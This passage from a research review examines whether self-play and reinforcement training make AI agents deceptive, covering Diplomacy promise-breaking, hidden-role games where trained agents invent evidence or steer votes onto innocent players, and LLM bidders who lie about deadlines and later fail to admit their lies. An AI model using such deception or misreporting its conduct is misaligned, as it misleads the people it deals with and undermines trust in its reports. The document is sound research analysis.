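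This shows that an agent can learn to be honest with frozen partners if they punish lies. Similarly, in the bargaining result, an agent that trained against a frozen hard bargainer learned to make concessions. Training against a fixed imitation of people therefore need not make an agent deceptive, provided the imitation retaliates enough when it is lied to. An imitation that reproduced people's trust but not their retaliation would teach the agent to deceive.

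The 99.8% figure is also a poor guide to how the last victim would feel. The Learned Deviator usually turned on its partners near the end (on average around turn 82 of 101 under the peace agreements), and it won 53% of the games in which it did so. It was often already ahead by then, so betrayal wasn't the only reason it won. Human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial late betrayal. A person who had trusted the agent for 80 turns might call it more manipulative than one that had broken small promises throughout.

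Nobody knows whether the punishment would last if all the agents kept learning. Punishing hurts the punisher's own results, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium. Some agents might do better if they stopped punishing or broke agreements. No people took part, so the study also can't show whether people would consider the punishment fair.

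### Language models in full-press Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without any training on the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave such models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and issue orders. The researchers contrast these models, none of which had learned Diplomacy by self-play, with Richelieu, a language-model agent from 2024 that used self-play to improve.

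Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models broke their promises, using eight games for each. The model under test always played France. GPT-4o identified its promises and then judged whether its next orders fulfilled them. Overall, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises, but the rate depended heavily on what they had promised:

| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To join an attack | To support a unit |
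|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept, but incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, and the models often did nothing. With its original instructions, Mistral Small told 59% of its units to stay put. Keeping a promise of support, however, requires a correct order that matches another player's move. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and smaller models found support orders particularly difficult. Since the count of broken promises includes failures to act, some of them were probably mistakes.

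These rates are shares of promises, so they aren't directly comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. The people in *Cooperate to Compete*, who failed to follow through on about 35% of their deals, are a closer comparison, though they played a different game. The models in Duffy and colleagues' study played only against other models, so we can't tell from their broken promises whether people would have felt deceived.

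*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, December 2025) compares how models and people negotiate. It sorts messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. In human games, players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, since players in strong positions may have more to talk about.

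The researchers then took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games and had three language models write the next reply. All three used a different mix of tactics from people, and differed particularly in their use of reassurance and personal thoughts. A model distilled for mathematical and coding reasoning was the least human-like. Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages brought all three closer to the human mix, though the measured gains were small. Li and colleagues did not train the models through self-play or have them play a full game.

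A more human style may make a model easier to understand, but the study doesn't show that it makes the model more honest. None of the eight tactics is lying, and a reassurance counts as the same tactic whether or not the sender is about to attack. The way Li and colleagues chose training messages could even favour deception. They kept messages from rounds in which the sender went on to gain supply centres, and some of those gains presumably came from attacking the player the sender had just reassured.

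## Hidden-role games: what training adds to lying that the rules require

Diplomacy players can keep their word for a whole game, but in a hidden-role game one side has little chance of winning unless it deceives the other, and every player knows this. We therefore learn little about an agent's training when it plays a werewolf and denies being one. It would be more informative if training changed how often the agent lies, what kinds of lies it tells, or whom it lies to. Lies by the honest side deserve particular attention because the rules seldom require them. Deception would be easier to attribute to training in a bidding contest, where nobody has to lie.

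These games also combine competition with cooperation, and theory predicts different results for each. The two sides play a zero-sum game against each other, so opponents that keep learning should come to ignore lies that carry no penalty. Teammates share interests, however, and copies on one team may develop signals that a human teammate couldn't follow.

### Concealment without words

In five-player Avalon, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies, who know each other. One Resistance player, Merlin, knows everyone's role from the start. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If it passes, the team members secretly choose success or failure. Resistance players have to choose success, but a single spy can make the mission fail. The spies win after three failed missions, and the Resistance wins after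 three successful ones unless a spy called the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is. Merlin therefore has to help the Resistance without appearing to know too much, so players on both sides have to conceal what they know.

In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) built DeepRole, an agent that learned this game by self-play without human data. It combines counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker programs, with neural networks that estimate each side's chance of winning. During a game, DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments. After every vote or mission, it rules out assignments that are now impossible. If a mission fails, for example, its members can't all belong to the Resistance. It also gives more weight to the assignments under which its own strategy would probably have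 made the moves it saw, so it interprets people as though they played like its copies.

People played against DeepRole on a popular Avalon website. They knew which players were bots, and they could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote messages nor read them. The researchers compared how often a fifth player won when that player was DeepRole and when it was a person:

| Fifth player | Other four players | Wins overall | As Resistance | As spy |
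|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | People | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| Person | People | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| Person | DeepRole | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |

DeepRole played only 80 games as the one AI alongside four people. Its overall lead was 12 points, about twice the standard error, but its lead as a spy was 8 points, about the same as its standard error. DeepRole was probably a better player than the average person on the site, but these games don't establish that it was a better deceiver.

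Self-play without human data can produce a good teammate for people, as it did in Avalon without talk. DORA, which also learned from scratch, did much worse in seven-player Diplomacy. One likely reason for the difference is that Avalon without talk leaves less room for private conventions. A player can only propose a team, approve or reject it, and pass or fail a mission, and the rules give each of these actions much the same meaning for everyone.

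DeepRole learned to mislead its own side. In a game that one player recorded with commentary, DeepRole was playing Merlin on his side, the Resistance, and kept rejecting teams he knew to be free of spies. Serrino and colleagues explain that it did this to seem ignorant. The player mistook the deception for stupidity and grew exasperated, but he benefited from it because the Resistance won. In another recorded game, a human Merlin openly proposed spy-free teams, and the DeepRole Assassin identified him.

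In a game this simple, one can in principle calculate how much pretence the rules require. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) reports exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with up to six players. These could serve as a baseline, like the bluffing rates in Kuhn's poker, and any concealment beyond them would count as something training had added. The optimal amount of lying is much harder to determine once players talk in English.

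### Choosing among ready-made lies

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, trained an agent to choose among statements written by GPT-3.5, without training GPT-3.5 itself. Their version of the game has two werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, and a Seer who can check each night whether one player is a werewolf. On the agent's turn to speak, GPT-3.5 judges how far to trust each player and writes three statements that follow different strategies. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, then picks one.

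Training never changes the language model, so the agent's English stays natural without a KL penalty. The lies also come from this unchanged model. In one example, it offered a werewolf three options: claim to be the Seer and accuse a particular player, cast suspicion on two others, or say very little. Training could only change when and how often the agent chose each kind of statement.

The main agent trained with a mixed population of players. In each game, its current network controlled four players, and the other three were earlier versions of it or untrained language models instructed to play in a certain style, such as "aggressive accuser". The researchers also trained a version by self-play alone. Against agents from the mixed population, that version won 66% of its games as a werewolf and 26% as a villager, compared with 70% and 30% for the main agent. These differences are too small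 to establish that the choice of partners mattered, and we can't tell from win rates whether the two agents lied differently.

The researchers then recruited 160 people, some of whom played in groups of six with one AI agent. In those games, the trained agent won 67% of the time as a werewolf and 36% as a villager. People in the same position won 66% and 38%, and an untrained agent won 54% and 29%. The margins of error are 5 to 8 points, so the trained agent was roughly as good as a person, but its advantage over the untrained one is less certain.

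A further test separated talk from other decisions. When the researchers let the network choose votes and night-time actions but not statements, the win rate fell by 4 points for werewolves and 2 for villagers. When they removed it from those decisions too, the rates fell by another 5 and 6 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that werewolves gain more from choosing their words because they need convincing lies, while villagers can be honest. The differences are again within the margins of error. If they are real, better votes and night-time choices helped werewolves at least as much as better lies did.

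Training also made the werewolves less likely to reveal their role by accident. GPT-3.5 reasoned privately as a werewolf before speaking as a villager, and it sometimes confused the two and revealed its role. The network learned not to choose such statements. The network could also time a lie well. In one published example, a werewolf who spoke last claimed to be the Seer because nobody else had, then accused an innocent player. In another, a werewolf avoided suspicion by voting against its partner, whom the Seer had already accused.

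The participants knew which players were AI, and the consent form warned them that these agents might lie. The researchers measured who won but not whether anyone felt misled or used.

### When the honest side invents evidence

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself, again without examples of human play. They used a simplified Among Us, with four crewmates and one imposter in a small grid of rooms. The imposter tries to kill the crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting the imposter out. When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice and then votes. Players see what happens in their own room, so a crewmate may have real evidence.

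As with the used-car bargainers, a KL penalty kept the agents close to the original language model rather than to an imitation of human players. The penalty needed careful tuning because, when it was too weak, the agents stopped writing in English within a few rounds of training and filled the discussions with random tokens.

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes developed private conventions. In some runs, they stayed silent during discussions and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. In others, they all waited in the starting room, where they could witness a murder or vote out anyone who left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but would have failed if the imposter had worked them out or if one crewmate hadn't known them. A person who joined a silent team and spoke up to help would have been voted out.

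Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by freezing one crewmate, which forced the agents to keep communicating in a way that a player outside their convention could follow. In the bargaining experiments, a frozen partner had instead taught agents to be stubborn.

The agents' reward had several parts. They earned points for winning and for correctly predicting the imposter. They also earned points for persuading others. Before and after each message, the program asked every living crewmate for their current suspicions and added up the probabilities they gave to the true imposter. The speaker's reward was the change in that total. Suppose a message raises two listeners' suspicion of the guilty player from 30% to 60%, while the speaker's own estimate stays the same. The speaker earns

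2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6,

whether or not the message is true.

The crewmates learned to accuse people by name and to cite observations, such as a certain player having just left the room with the body. Sarkar and colleagues report that the crewmates often made this evidence up. Their listeners ended up believing the truth about who the imposter was but a falsehood about what the speaker had seen. Training favoured the messages because of their effect on beliefs, so the invented evidence fits the definition of deception used here, even though the target was a teammate and both benefited. The rules don't require crewmates to lie; they lied because training rewarded persuasion.

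The researchers rewarded imposters for lowering suspicion of themselves. The imposters learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and accuse someone else. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, so this sometimes worked. Untrained imposters also made counter-accusations, perhaps because they were imitating the players who had spoken before them, but they did so less often.

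The untrained model won fewer than 20% of its games as the crew. Training with the full set of rewards produced roughly twice the win rate of training with rewards for wins and tasks alone. The imposter was frozen in the first stage of training, but later the two sides trained against earlier versions of each other. The crew's win rate then settled between 51% and 56%, even against imposters trained to beat it. This fits the theoretical prediction that listeners that keep learning limit how much a liar can gain, though the researchers don't report how often either side lied at each stage.

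### Rewarding influence itself

The most extensive study of this kind is by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They began with six games: Werewolf, One Night Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. In each game, one player learned while untrained language models with fixed parameters controlled the others. The learner played both honest and dishonest roles, and received 1 point if its side won and 0 otherwise.

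The models learned little from this reward. In Werewolf, the learner's win rate reached about 88%, then fell to 38%. In Avalon it rose from 23% to 39%, and in One Night Werewolf it ended about where it started. Results were best in Secret Hitler, where the win rate averaged 61%. The researchers point out that a player can argue well and still lose because of other players' mistakes, so a single win or loss gives little information about which messages helped.

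Of the agents trained separately for each Avalon role, only the Assassin improved steadily, and it did so by talking less. It gave short, agreeable replies throughout the game and focused on guessing who Merlin was. Rewarding an agent for winning doesn't necessarily make its lies more elaborate, even in a role that has to deceive.

Models improved more when the researchers rewarded a specific skill. One such skill was reading other players, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' sides in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. Another was influence, which Zhang and colleagues tested most directly with the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes the vote. The model playing the Minion chose an innocent player and earned its reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf.

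All five models became better at getting others to vote for a chosen target. Those votes rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B, and wins for the werewolf's team rose by 48.0% and 4.1% respectively. So training can make a model better at getting an innocent player condemned. But the listeners never learned to distrust the Minion, and in theory deception should work best against such listeners. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have succeeded through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or quirks of the particular listeners. They measured votes, so we don't know how often the Minion told an outright lie.

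Persuasion can also backfire on an agent's own team, when a persuasive player with poor judgement convinces its teammates to vote out the wrong person. In a test without training, Qwen3-4B's win rate on the honest side in Werewolf fell from 21% to 12% when researchers instructed it to plan its influence on others. When they also instructed it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, the win rate rose to 34%.

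Finally, the researchers trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for reading other players and influencing them. They kept the opponents fixed and again used a KL penalty to keep the agents close to the original language model. In nine-player Werewolf, the honest side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine different models playing the werewolves, it won between 72% and 96% of its games.

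These win rates resemble those of the silent crewmates, who also trained together. The tests changed only the werewolves, so the trained agents always had copies of themselves as teammates. We can't tell whether they were persuading one another with arguments anyone could follow or relying partly on private conventions. A KL penalty wouldn't rule out such conventions, because they can use ordinary English. Games in which people joined the honest side would be a better test.

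### What the raters saw

Zhang and colleagues also collected ratings of complete nine-player Werewolf games from before and after this joint training. The raters didn't know which version they were reading. There were 89 ratings of each, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading of other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
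| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

The researchers say these results show more favourable views of the agents' strategic competence, persuasiveness and social usefulness. But the trained agents still scored below the midpoint of the scale on every measure. The improvement in human-like play was not statistically significant, and the agents could still repeat accusations or abruptly change whom they suspected.

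The rated agents played the honest side and used their influence to get werewolves voted out. Nobody rated the Minion that had learned to direct votes at innocent players, so the ratings can't show that people approve of trained deception.

The raters also knew far more than a player would, because they saw everyone's role, the actions taken at night, and the trained agents' private beliefs and intentions. A reader who knows that the accused is a werewolf will probably find a forceful accusation reasonable, but an innocent player with no way to check it might feel pressured. In the Diplomacy games with labelled messages, by contrast, people judged messages addressed to them while they were still playing.

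None of the five questions was about deception, manipulation or fairness. Raters were instructed to consider whether the agents' public statements matched their private reasoning, so an insincere agent might have lost points. But this was one of several things to weigh, and an agent that sincerely suspected another player of being a werewolf could invent evidence against that player without contradicting its own beliefs.

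The paper also leaves unclear how many of the ratings came from people. It attributes all 178 to invited human participants, but refers to a "scalable evaluator" and reports a repeat analysis that excluded games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because that model overlapped with the evaluator. This suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings. If it rated both games in each of the 74 matched pairs, it would have supplied 148 ratings and people only 30.

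### Did training change the kind of lie?

To judge what training added, we need to know how language models deceive without it. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 controlled every player, with no training on the game. Another model, Gemini, classified deceptive messages as false statements, omissions of relevant facts, or equivocation, which is misleading vagueness, such as an impostor saying it was near the scene but didn't really notice what happened.

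Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive messages, and false statements only 2.2%. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but not from being vague. Equivocation was more frequent in games where players voted more people out (a correlation of 0.56), which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. None of the three types of deception predicted who won.

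This baseline warrants caution. Games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, so players may have equivocated more often because they talked more. No published category covers honest messages, so Gemini may have labeled some innocent vagueness as equivocation. Its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 messages, but the human coders agreed with each other on only 73%.

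Other untrained models produced almost the reverse of the Llama results. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft and classified both what imposters said and what they did. In 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, their counts imply that about 92% of the imposters' verbal deceptions were false claims and about 1% were equivocation. The most common verbal tactic was accusing someone else, which happened about eight times a game. Half of the imposter set-ups included worked examples of deceptive tactics, which may have encouraged lying, and Ahn and colleagues defined equivocation much more narrowly than the Llama study did. Still, a model evidently doesn't need training on the game to lie outright.

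The difference between a trained model's false accusations and Llama's vagueness therefore shouldn't be attributed to training. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. In Werewolf, the untrained model wrote the false Seer claims, and reinforcement learning determined when they were used. In the Among Us experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, untrained imposters made counter-accusations, and trained ones made more. Training seems to have made existing tactics more frequent or better timed. The trained crewmates' invented evidence is the most likely to be a new tactic, but untrained crewmates also often made up details of the game, though with no clear purpose.

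Training had a clearer effect on whether deception worked. Milkowski and Weninger found no link between equivocation and winning. In Ahn and colleagues' games, winning as an imposter correlated more with killing without witnesses (0.43) than with accusing others (0.16), and it had practically no correlation with giving false alibis. The Minions that Zhang and colleagues trained, however, changed how others voted, and their side won more often.

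None of these studies used a single definition of lying to count the same model's lies before and after training, so they can't show whether training moved models from equivocation to outright lies. They also provide little evidence that self-play in particular makes models more manipulative. The clearest gain in harmful influence came from training against frozen listeners, and the honest side invented evidence because it was rewarded for persuasion regardless of truth.

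## Simulated competition among language models

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for 50 imaginary contracts. Unlike a werewolf in a hidden-role game, a company bidding for a contract doesn't have to lie. They concluded that models free to improve their own strategies drift toward deception. Language models also played the clients and counted the lies.

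### Fifty contracts

In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder, a junior developer, could do the job for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other, a senior developer, could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Both bidders know the client's requirements, and the client can judge the bidders only by what they write.

GPT-4o played the client, with instructions to judge the bids from the bidders' statements alone. The first criterion was whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. GPT-4o received no information about whether the winner delivered. A junior developer who admitted to needing an extra week therefore did worse on that criterion, and one who lied risked little if the lie sounded consistent. GPT-4o also acted as auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's true costs and limits.

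After a session, the bidder read the transcript and the result, wrote down why it had won or lost, and revised its own instructions. Its weights never changed. The table shows the results when nobody had told the bidders that they could deceive, before and after the revision:

| Model | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim | False claims per session | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
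| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 6% → 48% |
| Grok 4 | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 4% → 36% |

### Did the bidders drift?

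Most of the deception was present before any revision, when 84% to 94% of sessions already contained a false claim. That share therefore had little room to rise. The best evidence of change is the share of turns with a false claim, which rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for every model. The number of false claims per session rose by only about a tenth on average.

Without any revision, telling bidders that they could misrepresent themselves raised GPT-5's share of deceptive turns from 64% to 78%, the same increase that the revision produced.

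Each run allowed only one revision, a limit Ying and colleagues chose to keep long-term drift from complicating their results. The experiment therefore can't show whether deception would keep growing, level off or decline, though the word "drift" suggests a continuing movement. They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in game theory means that once nearly everyone uses it, a newcomer who does something else scores worse. Testing this would have required introducing honest bidders into a population of deceivers.

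The figures from before the revision also raise doubts. They are the same as the results of a separate test in which each bidder sent a single proposal. When a session has only one turn, the share of deceptive turns must equal the share of deceptive sessions, but the paper reports 64% of turns and 94% of sessions for GPT-5. The client's instructions also required it to pick a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. They do in multi-turn debates, but in the single-proposal test they add up to 16% at most.

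The increase in wins is poor evidence that better lies won contracts. The revision procedure uses five-round sessions, so the before-and-after comparison may partly reflect a change of format. Even the highest win rate in the table, 48%, is below the 50% that bidders would average if the client always chose one of the two.

The auditor seems fairly reliable. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and largely agreed with it about which turns were deceptive (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also agreed with 96% of the client's choices, but they were applying the client's criteria to a transcript and weren't asked how they would feel about receiving the shop a week late.

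The client also never learned to distrust the bidders, like the buyer who keeps believing that every item is "good". The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when listeners don't learn than about the effects of self-play.

### Telling the bidders to be honest

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers varied the advice that bidders received before revising their strategies. One group got no advice, one was told that ethics were secondary to victory, and one was told "Do not lie, as being caught will ruin your reputation". The researchers had originally permitted all three groups to misrepresent themselves, so the group without advice wasn't a neutral baseline.

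With the honest advice, Gemini won every contest. The share of deceptive turns fell to about 40%, compared with 82% for Gemini and Qwen without advice. But Gemini and Kimi now made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define the number as a count of deceptive claims, so these bidders told more lies in fewer turns, and the test doesn't show how an honest bidder would have done.

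The researchers then tested strategies from one scenario in nine others. Unrevised bidders won 11% to 22% of these contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with the deceptive advice, while Qwen won 67% with the honest advice. The honest advice therefore transferred less well, by the equivalent of three scenarios out of nine, but it still gave Qwen at least three times the unrevised win rate.

The client's design probably explains much of this gap. A promise to meet any deadline works on every client that can't check it, while an honest pitch has to fit the facts of the job. The result might reverse if clients asked for references or withheld payment until delivery.

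When asked afterwards whether they had deceived anyone, bidders given honest advice or none admitted every case the auditor had found. Gemini and Qwen, when given the deceptive advice, failed to admit about 30% of their cases. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but a model told to win at all costs may have just kept lying. Some bidders admitted the act but gave it a milder name. Kimi called misleading the other side about its alternatives "bluffing", a standard part of bargaining. Many people would accept that description of haggling over a price, but probably not of giving a false delivery date.

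### Haggling with a copy

Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose trained bargainers became less honest, also tested five other models: the small Qwen3.5-9B, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model haggled with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The models weren't trained on the results, so this wasn't self-play training.

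In some negotiations, only one side knew the other's price limit. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of these better-informed agents between 1.01 and 1.26 out of 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It rated the other side's trust between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them. So the models routinely misled their copies, which were slightly too trusting.

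The measured rate of outright lying depends on the judge. Among better-informed agents run on the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, 4% to 7% received the lowest honesty score when GPT-5.2 was the judge, compared with 10% to 25% when GLM 5.2 was. The researcher who scored 20 negotiations by hand was stricter than all three model judges. The researcher's scores exactly matched Claude Fable 5's in 56% of cases and GPT-5.2's in only 27%. GPT-5.2 may also have been lenient toward itself, since Fable rated GPT-5.2 sellers 0.29 points lower than GPT-5.2 did. The models may therefore have been less honest than the main scores suggest.

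The researchers compared the deals with a standard benchmark, the Nash bargaining solution. If the seller will accept no less than s and the buyer will pay no more than b, it is the price p that maximises the product of their gains,

(p − s)(b − p).

The product is largest when p = (s + b)/2, halfway between the limits. When both sides knew both limits, the models settled close to that midpoint, and buyers got 50% to 56% of the available gain.

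Game theory generally predicts that when only one side knows both limits, that side will take most of the gain. With all five models, the uninformed side got most of it instead. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the gain, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%.

Not knowing the other side's limit seems to have made the agents bolder. They opened with an offer beyond that limit about two thirds of the time, compared with 5% to 7% when they knew it. The informed agents knew that a deal was possible and made concessions to get one. Their misleading messages don't seem to have helped, since informed sellers in GPT-5.2's negotiations got higher prices when the researchers removed the messages.

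These models, which had not trained on the game, thus misled their partners even when it brought no visible benefit. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, found the same tendency in a simpler setting. They had 18 models choose between two actions and then tell another player which one they had chosen. In one version, the players' interests were opposed, so a false message could benefit the sender. In others, honesty benefited both players, or the other player had already moved and the message could not affect the outcome. All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions without being instructed to deceive, generally more often when it could benefit them.

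### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025) did change their models' weights in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had a model write two sales pitches for the same product and asked 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, to choose between them. They then fine-tuned the model on the winning pitch, and did the same with election statements and social media posts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

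The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, then had GPT-4o check their messages against the source material. Two models, two training methods and three measures of false or misleading claims gave 12 comparisons. The rate of such claims rose in ten, but usually from a low starting point. In the largest increase, reported as 188.6%, the share of Qwen3-8B's social media posts that were false rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training reduced Llama 3.1's share from 7.78% to 5.53%.

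People then chose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. In 925 choices, they preferred the trained model's description 56.2% of the time. The model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so it became more persuasive mostly in ways other than making false claims. El and Zou asked people which description would make them more likely to buy the product, but not whether they felt misled.

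Here too, the audience did not learn during training. The results fit the prediction that training against such an audience encourages deception, but testing that prediction would require a comparison with an audience that learned to spot false claims.

### Self-play for better reasoning

Other researchers use self-play to improve language models' general reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation game, all zero-sum. One set of weights controlled both players, so the opponent improved as fast as the learner. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

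Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, expanded those three games into 336 variants. Language models wrote the new games, and automatic tests checked them. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, then trained it through self-play. Its average score on 13 tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after the imitation stage, and to 64.9% after self-play.

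Neither study measured honesty before or after training. Li and colleagues used a test called Web of Lies, but it is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. The closest result in SPIRAL is the win rate in the game Truth and Deception, which rose from 49.6% to 84.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which gives players no opportunity to lie, reached 79.9%, so most of the improvement probably had little to do with lying.

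SPIRAL nearly made the comparison needed to test how self-play affects honesty. Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games against it to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. The researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit a static opponent. Auditing the negotiation games could show whether it had also learned to mislead Gemini more than the self-play model misled its copy. The researchers could have compared each model's bluffing in Kuhn poker with the exact solution, but for these games they report win rates.

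Such an audit would be less informative for GAMESMITH. Players in its negotiation games propose swaps from a menu, which leaves little room for false statements. Most of the improvement also came from imitating the larger model, so researchers would need to measure honesty after each stage to know whether self-play changed it.

Taylor and Bergen found that models that did better on reasoning tests tended to misreport their actions more. This gives some reason to check whether teaching a model to reason makes it less honest, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that it does.

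### Anchoring a model to itself

The published training objectives for SPIRAL and GAMESMITH contain no KL penalty. The language models trained on bargaining, Among Us and Werewolf did have one, but it kept each model close to its own starting point, whereas the Diplomacy agents' penalty kept them close to recorded human play. Both penalties use the same formula, but for the language models τ gives the starting model's probabilities instead of people's.

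Suppose people mislead the client in 20% of bids and the starting model does so in 90%. These rates are invented, although the second is close to what the auditor found in the bidding contests. With λ = 1, the trained model would mislead the client at these rates:

| Anchor | If misleading pays 1 point more | If honesty pays 1 point more |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 8% |
| Starting model | 96% | 77% |

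Even when honesty earns a higher reward, the model penalized for moving away from its starting point still misleads clients in most of its bids. A stronger penalty makes this worse because it preserves whatever deception the model started with. At λ = 10, the model would mislead clients 89% of the time, almost as often as before training.

A penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point can also preserve honesty. If the starting model lies less than people do in a game, anchoring it to human play would pull it toward more lying. The choice of starting model can therefore matter as much as the training. On the honesty scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, untrained Qwen3-8B scored about 2.0. The largest drop after their training was 0.85 points, for sellers when neither side knew the other's limit. This brought the score down to roughly where the Claude and GPT models had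 started, though the test settings differed somewhat. A penalty that kept Claude Opus 4.7 unchanged would preserve a score of about 1.1.

The penalty in that experiment was also weak, with a weight of only 0.001. The researchers didn't train a version without it, so we don't know whether it prevented any dishonesty. El and Zou cite a study by Kaczér and colleagues in another setting, where a KL penalty reduced the misaligned behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on harmful data, with some loss of performance.

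Even a stronger KL penalty may be a poor defence against lies, because it measures changes in the probability of words, and a lie can differ from the truth by a single word. One post in *Moloch's Bargain* reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the news article said at least 78. If the starting model would have written "80" one time in twenty, always writing it adds only log 20, or about 3, to the KL divergence. Rewriting the whole post in a new but truthful style could add far more.
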